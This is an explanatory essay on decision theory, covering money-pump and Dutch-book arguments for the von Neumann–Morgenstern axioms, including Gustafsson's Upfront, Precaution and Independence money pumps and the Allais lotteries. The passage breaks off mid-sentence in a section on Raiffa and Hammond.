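# Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

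## What are money pumps and Dutch books meant to prove?

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, money-pump and Dutch-book arguments are meant to show that a pattern of attitudes is irrational. They do this by describing trades or bets that a person with those attitudes would accept and that would leave them worse off for certain. A money pump, which targets preferences, is a set of offers, all known to the agent in advance, that leads the agent to pay for what they could have kept for free. A Dutch book targets credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers use money pumps mainly to defend expected utility theory, the view that a rational agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

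### The four axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its standard foundation in 1944. Their subject was preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure thing is the special case with one outcome. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. For all prospects X, Y and Z, the axioms are:

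- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two prospects, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No prospect is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, decides the comparison.

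The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that, for all prospects X and Y,

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o)·u(o),

where P_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X. (This version covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.) The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, much like a temperature scale.

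By convention, the agent's best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee exactly one probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. If it is 0.7, then by Independence a coin flip between this outcome and the worst one is as good as a coin flip between the 0.7 gamble and the worst one. The second coin flip gives a 0.35 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so the utility of both is 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0.

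So the utilities summarize preferences that already satisfy the axioms. The theorem shows someone who violates Independence that no such function fits their preferences, but it does not by itself give them a reason to change those preferences. Whether rationality requires Completeness is a particularly open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many think rationality constrains the judgements people actually make but does not require them to have a judgement about every pair of options. On that view, someone may have a preferential gap between two options, neither preferring one nor being indifferent. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that such gaps could be filled without violating any other requirement.

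In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz says that to get from the theorem to a claim about how people should choose, one has to explain why the axioms are requirements of rationality. One answer, which he calls attractive, is that people who violate them will make patently bad choices in certain problems with several stages. This answer is modeled on an older argument about belief.

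### Dutch books and degrees of belief

Frank Ramsey sketched the argument in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Its conclusion is that credences should obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, every logical truth gets credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that either is true equals the sum of their individual credences.

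Dutch book arguments link belief to money by assuming that an agent with credence q in a proposition should regard qS as the fair price of a bet that pays a stake S if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The agent should be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. The Dutch book theorem states that if someone's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.

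Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. She will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet pays off, so she spends $1.20, gets $1 back, and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, a bookie could buy the two bets from her for $0.80 and collect $1. Even if her credences added up to only slightly more or less than 1, the bookie could make her loss large by raising the stakes.

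None of this would count against Ann if everyone were in the same position. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It states that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to someone whose credences obey the axioms. Each bet has an expected value of zero by that person's credences, and expected values add up, so the whole set also has an expected value of zero. A set that lost in every possible case would have a negative expected value. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, Ann would pay $1 for a certain $1.

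Pettigrew (2019), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses an objection to the pricing rule by Brian Hedden, who argues that expected utility, calculated with the agent's actual credences, should fix what she pays. In Ann's case, a bet on rain bought for x dollars wins her 1 − x if it rains and loses her x if it does not, and she gives each outcome a weight of 0.6. Her expected gain and loss are equal at x = 0.5, so she would pay $1 for the pair of bets and lose nothing. One of Pettigrew's replies is to let agents pay any price that either rule allows, which makes a revised version of the argument possible.

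Frederic Schick's "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) raises a different worry, that bets which are fair individually may not be fair together. The Dutch book argument assumes what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay one price for the first bet and another for the second, she ought to pay the sum for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a case where this can fail. A man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two wagers for the chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper for the ride, but refuse to take both because he could lose his bus fare and have to walk home. Similarly, Ann may buy the first bet, notice that the second would complete a sure loss, and decline it.

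One reply to the bus case is that dollars are the wrong measure, because losing the second $2 hurts the man far more than losing the first. If the bets paid out in utility, the interference would disappear, but this assumes that the utilities of separate bets add up, which is close to what Schick questioned. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, offers a better reply, which locates the problem in Ann's valuations rather than in her losses to the bookie. Her two bets together are a guaranteed dollar under another description. If she values them at $1.20 under one description and $1 under the other, she has given a single option two conflicting valuations, a flaw Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". She has this flaw whether or not she ever buys the second bet. The argument still assumes that she values the pair at the sum of its parts, so it seems to have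 real force only where the bets do not affect each other's worth. For small stakes that is a reasonable assumption.

Even a flawless Dutch-book argument would not defend the four axioms, which need an argument aimed directly at preferences. A Dutch-book argument constrains how credences fit together, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a prospect as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* interprets those probabilities as objective chances. Someone can have impeccable credences about the weather and still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. The Dutch book can't support the axioms indirectly either, because it already relies on a theory of how agents value bets. Ramsey's own essay sets out the laws of preference first and then mentions a "cunning bettor" in passing.

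### Mr. S and the three jobs

That argument first appeared in print in 1955. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, set out conditions on a rational ranking: strict preference is transitive, equivalence is transitive, and for any two alternatives exactly one of three things holds, that the first is preferable, that the second is, or that they are equal. To defend the transitivity of preference they describe a Mr. S, to whom a cynical department head offers a choice of three jobs:

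| Job | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| a | Full professor | $5,000 |
| b | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| c | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S prefers a to b because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and he prefers b to c for the same reason. But he prefers c to a because a $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the extra prestige. Each preference has a sensible reason.

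Davidson and colleagues first criticize Mr. S's preferences without appealing to money. They propose that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative. Whichever job Mr. S takes, he prefers another, so his preferences make a rational choice impossible.

The department head then offers Mr. S the associate professorship for a small payment, since Mr. S prefers b to c, and Mr. S gives him $25. Mr. S also prefers a to b, so he pays another $25 for the full professorship. As Mr. S walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back and says he has just realised that Mr. S would rather have c than a, which can also be arranged, "provided ...". A third payment would return Mr. S to the assistant professorship, $75 poorer, and the cycle could then repeat. According to a footnote in the paper, Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation inspired the example.

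Davidson and colleagues anticipate the objection that Mr. S might be changing his mind between trades. They answer that an alternative whose value has changed over time counts as a new alternative, and they suggest treating preferences as dispositions that last for a while, with single choices as evidence for them. If Mr. S had changed his view of a and c between trades, he would not be shown to be irrational.

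They offer much less on comparability. They concede that it may make no sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and respond by applying the condition only to sets of options that the person can compare. This keeps their definition tidy, but it assumes Completeness instead of arguing for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom covers all prospects, so the same restriction cannot save it.

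### From exploitable to irrational

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out the modern form of a money-pump argument. To defend a supposed requirement of rationality, one describes a possible situation in which an agent who violates it, but is otherwise rational, pays for something they could have kept for free. The agent must know from the start every choice they will face. The payment need not be in money. The agent need only end up with a soured option, A−, instead of A, where A− is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. Gustafsson also assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get it, so an agent can't avoid the argument simply by preferring never to pay.

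For the loss to reflect on the agent's preferences, the exploiter must know nothing relevant that the agent does not. A collector who sells a painting cheaply to a dealer who knows its true value has been unlucky or ill-informed, but need not have been irrational. Wlodek Rabinowicz applies this condition to both Dutch books and money pumps. Once ignorance and bad reasoning are ruled out, only the preferences themselves can be blamed for the loss.

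An obvious objection to the word "possible" in Gustafsson's definition is that most people will never meet a cynical department head, and those who do can walk away. This would be a good objection if exploitation were bad simply as a harm, since cyclic preferences would then be a negligible risk. Alan Hájek pointed out another problem with the harm reading in the case of Dutch books. If Ann's bets are reversed, so that she sells the pair for $1.20 and pays out $1, her incoherent credences earn her a sure $0.20. The possibility of a sure loss therefore seems to count against her credences no more than the possibility of a sure gain counts in their favor.

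Most defenders therefore treat exploitability as a symptom of irrationality. Two people with the same preferences are equally rational or irrational, even if only one of them meets an exploiter, so the fault has to lie in something they share. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes David Lewis, who noted that there are not many "sneaky Dutchmen" around and that one can always refuse to do business with them. Lewis thought it irrational to hold contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. In 2013, Gustafsson made a similar argument about preferences, without an exploiter, that repeats the first complaint of 1955. If Mr. S faces one choice among all three jobs, he prefers another job to whichever one he picks.

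Levy doubts that the fault is so easy to isolate. He argues that someone's preferences between pairs of options need not settle what they prefer when all three are available. His example is John Broome's Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home, because staying home instead of mountaineering would look cowardly. Maurice may be content to choose Rome when offered all three. One can answer that staying home when the alternative is mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is Rome, in which case Maurice has no cycle. But if every apparent cycle could be redescribed this way, a ban on cycles would forbid nothing. Levy concludes that removing the exploiter does not rescue the argument. But his objection suggests a reason to keep the sequence of trades. The department head only ever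 offers Mr. S two jobs at a time, so the argument needs only Mr. S's preferences between pairs.

Whether Mr. S would accept those trades depends on how he reasons about the sequence. The 1955 story assumes that he is myopic, meaning that he treats each offer as if it were the only one he would ever get. Decision theorists draw such a sequence as a decision tree, in which each choice is a node and each option is a branch leading to an outcome or another node. An agent who knows the whole tree can instead use backward induction, first predicting their later choices and then choosing now based on those predictions. This relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what can still be reached from it. Advocates of resolute choice, who think an agent may follow an adopted plan even against their present preferences, reject that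 principle.

Suppose Mr. S holds job c and knows that exactly three offers are coming, at $25 each. At the last offer he would pay to swap a for c. If he accepts the second offer, then, he will end up with c and be $75 down, but if he declines it he will keep b and be only $25 down. He prefers b to c, so he will decline. The first offer is therefore a choice between b for $25 and c for nothing, and he takes b. He pays only once, for a job he prefers to the one he had. Schwarz analyzes a tree of the same shape and concludes that the traditional pump fails against anyone who knows what is coming, although a different arrangement of the offers can still exploit them.

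## Can someone who sees the offers coming still be exploited for cyclic or incomplete preferences?

Foresight stops the classic pump because the agent can end it at any point by refusing a trade. Call Mr. S's three jobs A (full professor), B (associate professor) and C (assistant professor), so that he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and suppose he now starts with A. In a simplified version of the pump, the department head offers him C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, where A− is job A less a $25 payment. Mr. S prefers A− to B, since $25 is too little to reverse his preference for A over B. If he looks ahead, he takes C and pays nothing, refusing B because he would then trade it for A−, which he likes less than C.

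Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) shows that adding more options or more rounds does not help the exploiter. An agent who reasons backward knows where accepting the first offer would lead and can avoid that result by refusing, so he accepts only if he prefers it to what he already has. By 2000 many philosophers had concluded that cyclic preferences are not exploitable. Rabinowicz had argued the same in 1995, but in the fall of 1997 he found a pump that works against an agent with foresight.

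### Repeating the refused offer

Rabinowicz's pump has three rounds and a persistent exploiter, the department head, who repeats an offer in the next round whenever Mr. S refuses it. In the last round, Mr. S accepts whatever trade he is offered, because he prefers what it would give him and no more offers will follow.

His choice in the second round depends on what he did in the first. If he accepted C, he can now trade it for B, which would lead to A− in the last round, or keep it, which would lead to B. He prefers A− to B, so he trades. If he refused C, he still has A, and the department head offers him C again. Accepting would lead to B and refusing to C, so he accepts. In the first round, then, accepting C leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. He prefers A−, so he accepts, makes all three trades, and pays $25 for the job he already had.

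This calculation includes predictions about what Mr. S would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that someone who has just acted irrationally might well doubt that he will act rationally next. Suppose Mr. S thinks that if he accepted the opening trade, he would then choose badly and end up with C. Refusing leads to B, which he prefers to C, so refusing is rational and accepting is a mistake. He expects to choose badly only after a mistake, so the story is consistent, and in it he never pays. Excluding it requires the strong assumption that a rational agent stays rational, and trusts himself to, even after acting irrationally.

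### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove this assumption by reversing the order of the offers. Mr. S has A, and the department head makes him up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one. The first offer is to pay $25 and keep A. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, he can swap A for C.

At the last offer he would take C, which he prefers to A. Turning down B would therefore leave him with C, so he would take B. Turning down A− at the start would then leave him with B, so he takes A−. He has paid $25 for a job he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

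In this pump, called the Upfront Money Pump, every move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence, so we don't need to know how Mr. S would behave after an irrational move. Suppose that refusing to pay and then refusing B were both rational. Mr. S would still be rational when offered C, and he would take it. Refusing B would then mean choosing C over B, which is irrational given his preferences. So if refusing to pay is rational, he would go on to take B. Refusing to pay then means choosing B over A−, which is also irrational given his preferences. The only assumption needed is that someone who has made no irrational moves so far remains rational, and expects to remain so for as long as his moves are rational.

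The same design works for a cycle of any length: the agent can either pay to keep the option he has or be offered the others one by one. It can also cost him far more than $25. Suppose that, however much he has already paid, Mr. S would always pay one cent more for the option he prefers. The exploiter can then keep adding offers to the start of the sequence, each priced one cent above the next, until the first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. Few people would keep their preferences at such prices, and Mr. S certainly wouldn't, since his depend on salary differences of $500 and $1,000, but the basic argument requires only the small loss.

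One could defend the payment itself. When Mr. S pays, he can't really keep A for free, since he knows he would swap it for B. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying is rational given his preferences and blames the preferences, because they are why he can't count on himself to keep A. Gustafsson also considers an agent who follows a rule called self-regulation. Where possible, this agent never takes a path that might lead, through rational choices, to something he would reject in a single choice among everything available. Mr. S would never pick A− from a menu that included A, so the rule forbids paying. Gustafsson mainly answers that the proof above still applies to such an agent. He also describes a variation in which paying and refusing both lead to gambles the rule is meant to avoid, so the rule can't help.

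In 2014, Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that does not rely on predictions. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and may trade a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B, plus a small payment, for one of A. She prefers to make each trade whatever she does about the others, but all three together return her to her original bundle with less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that the pump covers only goods that come in units, which jobs do not. The pump also requires that her preferences for extra units do not depend on how many she has, and that accepting one trade does not affect how she responds to the next.

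The Upfront pump seems to answer the foresight objection, since it works even if the agent foresees the offers. Gustafsson (2024) makes this point in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* and remarks that it has not quite caught on, citing recent work by Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick.

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but doubts that this alone shows them to be irrational. He compares them with the credences of someone who expects a brainwashing to make her unduly sceptical about some proposition. She has good reason not to adopt now the credence she expects to have later, yet Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookie can exploit such a person with bets spread over time. If well-grounded credences can be exploitable, perhaps well-grounded cyclic preferences can be too. The comparison is limited, however, because her losses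 come from a defect she foresees in her later self, whereas Mr. S has the same preferences throughout and has no complaint about any of them.

### From cycles to Transitivity

Transitivity forbids more than cycles of strict preference. Suppose someone likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Let A be coffee with three lumps, B with one and C with two. She strictly prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. This violates transitivity, because she likes B at least as much as C and C at least as much as A, and so should like B at least as much as A. The Upfront pump does not work on her, because she does not prefer C to A and so need not make the last trade.

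*Money-Pump Arguments* offers two ways to extend the argument to her. One is to add a small charge for each extra lump. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she should prefer the cheaper of the two. That means she should prefer one lump for free to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. But she would also prefer three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront pump applies to them.

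This method assumes that a small charge always breaks an indifference, which is a special case of Transitivity. But someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Anyone who thinks such preferences are rational will reject the assumption. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, so his money pump against gaps would also work against it.

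His other method, first published in 2010, uses three gambles that rotate the options across three events. Exactly one of the events will happen, and each has some chance of happening.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

The extra premise is a dominance principle, under which a rational agent prefers one gamble to another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. In event 1, G1 gives the coffee drinker A where G2 gives her B, and she prefers A. In event 2 she gets B instead of C, and in event 3 C instead of A, and she is indifferent in both cases. So she should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning she should prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, and the Upfront pump applies to the gambles. Defenders of the Austin and Boston preferences have no special reason to reject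 this principle, but it is somewhat controversial because it is close to the Independence axiom.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, questions how widely the dominance principle applies. He does not dispute the principle itself, although he stresses that it is a new requirement of rationality. Each preference in the cycle of gambles depends on a single event, the one in which the choice is between A and B. If the agent is certain this event will not happen, the preference disappears and so does the cycle. The exploiter could use a roulette wheel, but the agent might not believe what he says about it. Mongin considers this his milder objection, and it does seem mild, because the argument needs only one possible situation in which the exploitation works, and its defenders can specify an agent who trusts the wheel.

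His more serious objection is that preferences can depend on the events themselves. He imagines a rock climber who is choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso but does not know how able he will be in a year. If his ability is excellent, he will find all three climbs equally dull, and if it is mediocre, he will find them equally horrendous. Only if it is fair will he prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, which is about 750 metres lower, while being indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. Gambles on his ability then involve only one strict preference between climbs, and Mongin shows that a cycle needs at least three. He argues that a roulette wheel would not help, because each colour would still be compatible with all three levels of ability. One possible answer is that the exploiter can wait until the climber knows his ability will be fair, and spin the wheel then.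 Mongin concludes that the argument is restricted in scope, not that it is invalid.

Neither method deals with someone who likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C but has no ranking of A and C. Gustafsson needs an argument for Completeness to exclude that violation of Transitivity.

### Preferential gaps

Suppose Ann works as a nurse (A) and could work as a carpenter (B). She has a preferential gap between the jobs, meaning that she prefers neither but is not indifferent. If she were indifferent, a $100 pay cut in the nursing job would make her prefer carpentry. Instead, she prefers A to A−, the nursing job with the cut, but still can't rank A− against B. Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap, and counts a pair as indifferent if making either option even slightly worse would settle the comparison. He also assumes that the insensitivity is symmetrical,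 so a small cut in the carpenter's pay would not settle it either.

Philosophers often use the same test as evidence that someone's preferences are incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which it shows this. They argue that such cases need not make rational choice impossible, and may threaten it only if the preferences are complete. Ann's situation suggests why. She prefers A to A−, so she would violate Transitivity if she had to call B exactly as good as both.

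On Gustafsson's account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compares them. A person can therefore have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answers the objection that no human mind could satisfy completeness. But Ann still violates the axiom, because she has compared the two jobs and has no ranking of them.

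The simplest pump against her consists of two trades, from A to B and then from B to A−. She can't rank the options in either trade, so neither seems irrational, and if she makes both, she is still a nurse but has lost $100. However, her preferences don't require her to make either trade, so she can be exploited but doesn't have to be. She might stop at B, in which case the exploiter has only swapped one job for another.

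Gustafsson thinks Ann should refuse the trade from A to B in any case. He proposes a precaution principle for an agent who can either take X or move on to a choice between X− and some other option Y. If she knows the whole problem, prefers X to X−, and does not prefer Y to X−, rationality requires her to take X, because moving on offers no improvement and risks a loss.

He also derives the principle. It would be irrational for Ann to end up with A− when she could have kept A. If she does so with her credences and preferences in order, at least one of her choices must have been irrational. It can't be the trade from B to A−, because, by decision-tree separability, only the options still open matter there, and she does not prefer B to A−. So the irrational choice is the trade from A to B. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so that trade is irrational even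 if she then keeps B. With this last step, *Money-Pump Arguments* reverses Gustafsson's view in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the trade from A to B would be permissible if she went on to keep B.

### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent who takes precautions is safe from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson builds another pump that exploits her caution and forces her to pay. Ann again starts with A. Let A−− be the nursing job with a $200 cut and B− the carpentry job with a $100 cut, and suppose neither cut is large enough to settle the comparison between nursing and carpentry.

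| Offer | If Ann accepts | If Ann refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | She keeps A |

At offer 4 she can't rank A and B−, so she might choose either. At offer 3 she can take B or move on to a choice between B− and A. B− is a soured version of B, and she does not prefer A to B−, so under the precaution principle she must take B. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A−− and B, which she also can't rank, so she might choose either. At offer 1 she can take A− or move on, in which case she might end up with A−− or B. A−− is a soured version of A−, and she does not prefer B to A−−, so under the same principle she must take A−. She pays $100 for a job she could have kept by refusing every offer.

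Refusing A−− would be permissible and would lead to further offers, so backward induction does not always end the sequence here, unlike in the Upfront pump. Gustafsson still gives a similar proof by contradiction, which does not assume that Ann would trust herself after an irrational move.

The precaution principle is harder to accept if Ann is sure she will choose well later. Suppose she knows she has a settled habit of choosing nursing whenever she can't rank her options. She would keep A at offer 4. At offer 3 she would therefore be choosing between B and A, and her habit would favor A. At the two earlier offers she would be choosing between A and a soured version of A, so she would refuse both and pay nothing. If her habit favored carpentry instead, she would refuse the first two offers and take B at the third, again paying nothing. Either way she would act like someone with complete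 preferences, although she still has no preference between the jobs, so it is hard to see what she needs to guard against.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about Ann's credences, so its premises should be just as plausible if she is certain of what she will do. He suspects that the objection seems plausible because of a different idea, that someone with a settled habit for such cases would be irrational to break it. If breaking it were irrational, taking A− after giving up A could be irrational even though Ann does not prefer B to A−, and the derivation would fail. But this idea conflicts with decision-tree separability, as do rules that rely on remembering which options one has refused.

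This reply moves the disagreement to separability without showing that the confident Ann does anything foolish. The Upfront pump also relies on separability, but there Mr. S has a strict preference at every offer. Ann's preferences leave some of her choices open, so a habit or a rule can naturally settle them, and the argument works only if she is not allowed to count on that. *There are no coherence theorems*, which stresses that money-pump conclusions depend on substantive assumptions, also mainly targets the completeness pump.

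If the argument for Completeness fails, part of the argument for Transitivity still holds. The method of small charges and the method of rotating gambles both work without Completeness against any chain in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next but strictly prefers the last to the first. They would still rule out Mr. S's cycle and the coffee drinker's preferences, but not the preferences of someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but cannot rank A and C.

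## Do the arguments also cover the axioms about risk, independence and continuity?

The pumps against Mr. S's cycle and Ann's preferential gap involve jobs they can have for certain. Independence and Continuity concern risk, so a pump for either axiom needs prospects that depend on chance. Gustafsson gives a money pump for Independence, but his argument for Continuity is not quite one.

### A million for sure

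Suppose Clara prefers $1M for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3M, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But when she has to choose between a two-in-three chance of $1M and a one-in-three chance of $3M, she goes for the $3M, since she could end up with nothing either way and it is the bigger prize.

Her second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing. Both mixtures can be run on a wheel that stops on green two times in three and on red otherwise. Red gives Clara nothing, and green gives her one of the first two options. If green gives her the sure million, she has a two-in-three chance of $1M. If it gives her the one-in-two chance of $3M, her overall chance of $3M is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Since she prefers the sure million, Independence requires her to prefer the two-in-three chance of $1M to the one-in-three chance of $3M, but she doesn't. No utilities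 fit both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > 1/2·u($3M). Multiplying both sides by 2/3 gives 2/3·u($1M) > 1/3·u($3M), which contradicts the second preference.

The Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* exploits this conflict. Clara starts with the one-in-three chance of $3M, set up so that she gets a one-in-two chance of the money if the wheel stops on green. Before the spin, the exploiter says he will make no further offers if she pays him $100. If she refuses, he spins the wheel, and on green he offers her $1M in exchange for her one-in-two chance.

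Clara knows she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay would leave her with a two-in-three chance of $1M, while paying would leave her with a one-in-three chance of $3M, less $100. She prefers the second, assuming $100 is too little to reverse her preference, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept the same chance of $3M without paying the $100. Because the same spin settles both cases, she is $100 worse off wherever the wheel stops.

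As in the Upfront pump, the recommended move ends the sequence, so the argument doesn't depend on how Clara would behave after a mistake. It also doesn't need Completeness or Transitivity, but it does assume that she will choose by her preferences once the wheel has stopped, which advocates of resolute choice deny.

The conflict also arises without an exploiter. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020), an agent like Clara faces only the wheel and, if it lands on green, a free choice between the two options. Before the spin, she prefers the plan to take the one-in-two chance, but if the wheel landed on green, she would prefer the million. She therefore acts against one of her preferences whichever plan she follows.

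### The stronger form of Independence

The pump establishes only a weak form of Independence, which says that if Clara prefers X to Y, she must not prefer the mixture containing Y to the mixture containing X. The theorem needs the strong form, which requires her to prefer the mixture containing X. If she preferred the sure million but were indifferent between the two mixtures, or had a preferential gap between them, she would violate only the strong form, and the pump would not work on her.

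Gustafsson proves that the difference between the weak and strong forms of Independence matters by inventing a deliberately implausible theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a prospect is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. Rankings by this value satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the weak form of Independence. A good outcome has value 1 and a neutral one has value 0, so the good outcome ranks higher. But mixing each half and half with a cancelling outcome gives two prospects of value 0, so they rank equally. This violates the strong form, so expected utility can't represent the theory's rankings.

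Gustafsson adds three premises to reach the strong form. Completeness rules out a preferential gap between the mixtures. Transitivity and a stochastic dominance principle, on which making one part of a mixture worse makes the whole mixture worse, together rule out indifference between them.

Suppose Clara were indifferent between her two mixtures. She would still prefer $999,900 for sure to the one-in-two chance of $3M. A two-in-three chance of $999,900 is worse than a two-in-three chance of $1M, by dominance, and so is also worse than the one-in-three chance of $3M, by Transitivity. She therefore has the preferences that the pump exploits, with $999,900 in place of $1M.

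The dominance principle is a special case of strong Independence, in which one option is a soured version of the other. Opponents of Independence can accept this special case, and Lara Buchak, who defends some violations of the axiom, accepts a stronger dominance principle. Completeness is the more doubtful premise. If preferential gaps are rational, someone could prefer the sure million, have a gap between the two mixtures, and never be forced to pay.

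### The Allais lotteries

The most famous objection to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who described four lotteries of this kind in 1953:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. L1 and L2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. If we ignore that column, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4.

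Clara's pump works only if the agent has a preference between the two options before they are mixed, which here are $1M for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5M. Someone with Allais's preferences might be indifferent between those. *Money-Pump Arguments* notes that the preferences would then not by themselves violate even the strong form of Independence, although they would still conflict with expected utility theory. Gustafsson therefore uses a second pump.

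The agent starts with a ticket that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. She can pay $100 at once to receive no more offers. If she refuses, the exploiter flips the coin. He then offers to replace L3 with L4 on heads, or L2 with L1 on tails, charging $200 in either case. She would accept either swap, assuming her preferences are strong enough to outweigh the fee.

If she refuses to pay at the start, she therefore gets a coin flip between L4 and L1, less $200. That coin flip has the same overall chances as the ticket she already holds: 5% for $5M, 50% for $1M and 45% for nothing. Since the chances are the same either way, she pays $100 at the start rather than lose $200, even though refusing every offer would have cost her nothing.

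The argument assumes that she prefers to have less money deducted when the chances are the same, which someone who dislikes risk can readily accept. It seems a strong argument against Allais's preferences, unless she can rationally refuse the later swaps.

Gustafsson applies the same pump to a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The only difference between the two choices is whether a yellow ball wins.

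Another defense of Allais's preferences redescribes the outcomes. In *Why MEU?*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz suggests that someone who wins nothing when a prize was almost certain may feel considerable frustration. The $0 in L2 is then a worse outcome than the $0 in L4, and the preferences can fit expected utility theory. But this defense shows that the person satisfies Independence, so it is no objection to the axiom. It also doesn't help someone who would feel no frustration and simply dislikes risk.

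### Raiffa and Hammond

Both pumps adapt older arguments. Howard Raiffa used a sequence of choices against Allais's preferences in 1968, but his agent does not end up worse off in every possible case than if she had refused all offers, so Gustafsson does not count the argument as a money pump. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond published a forerunner of Clara's pump, along with a more general argument that needs no exploiter. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates its three assumptions:

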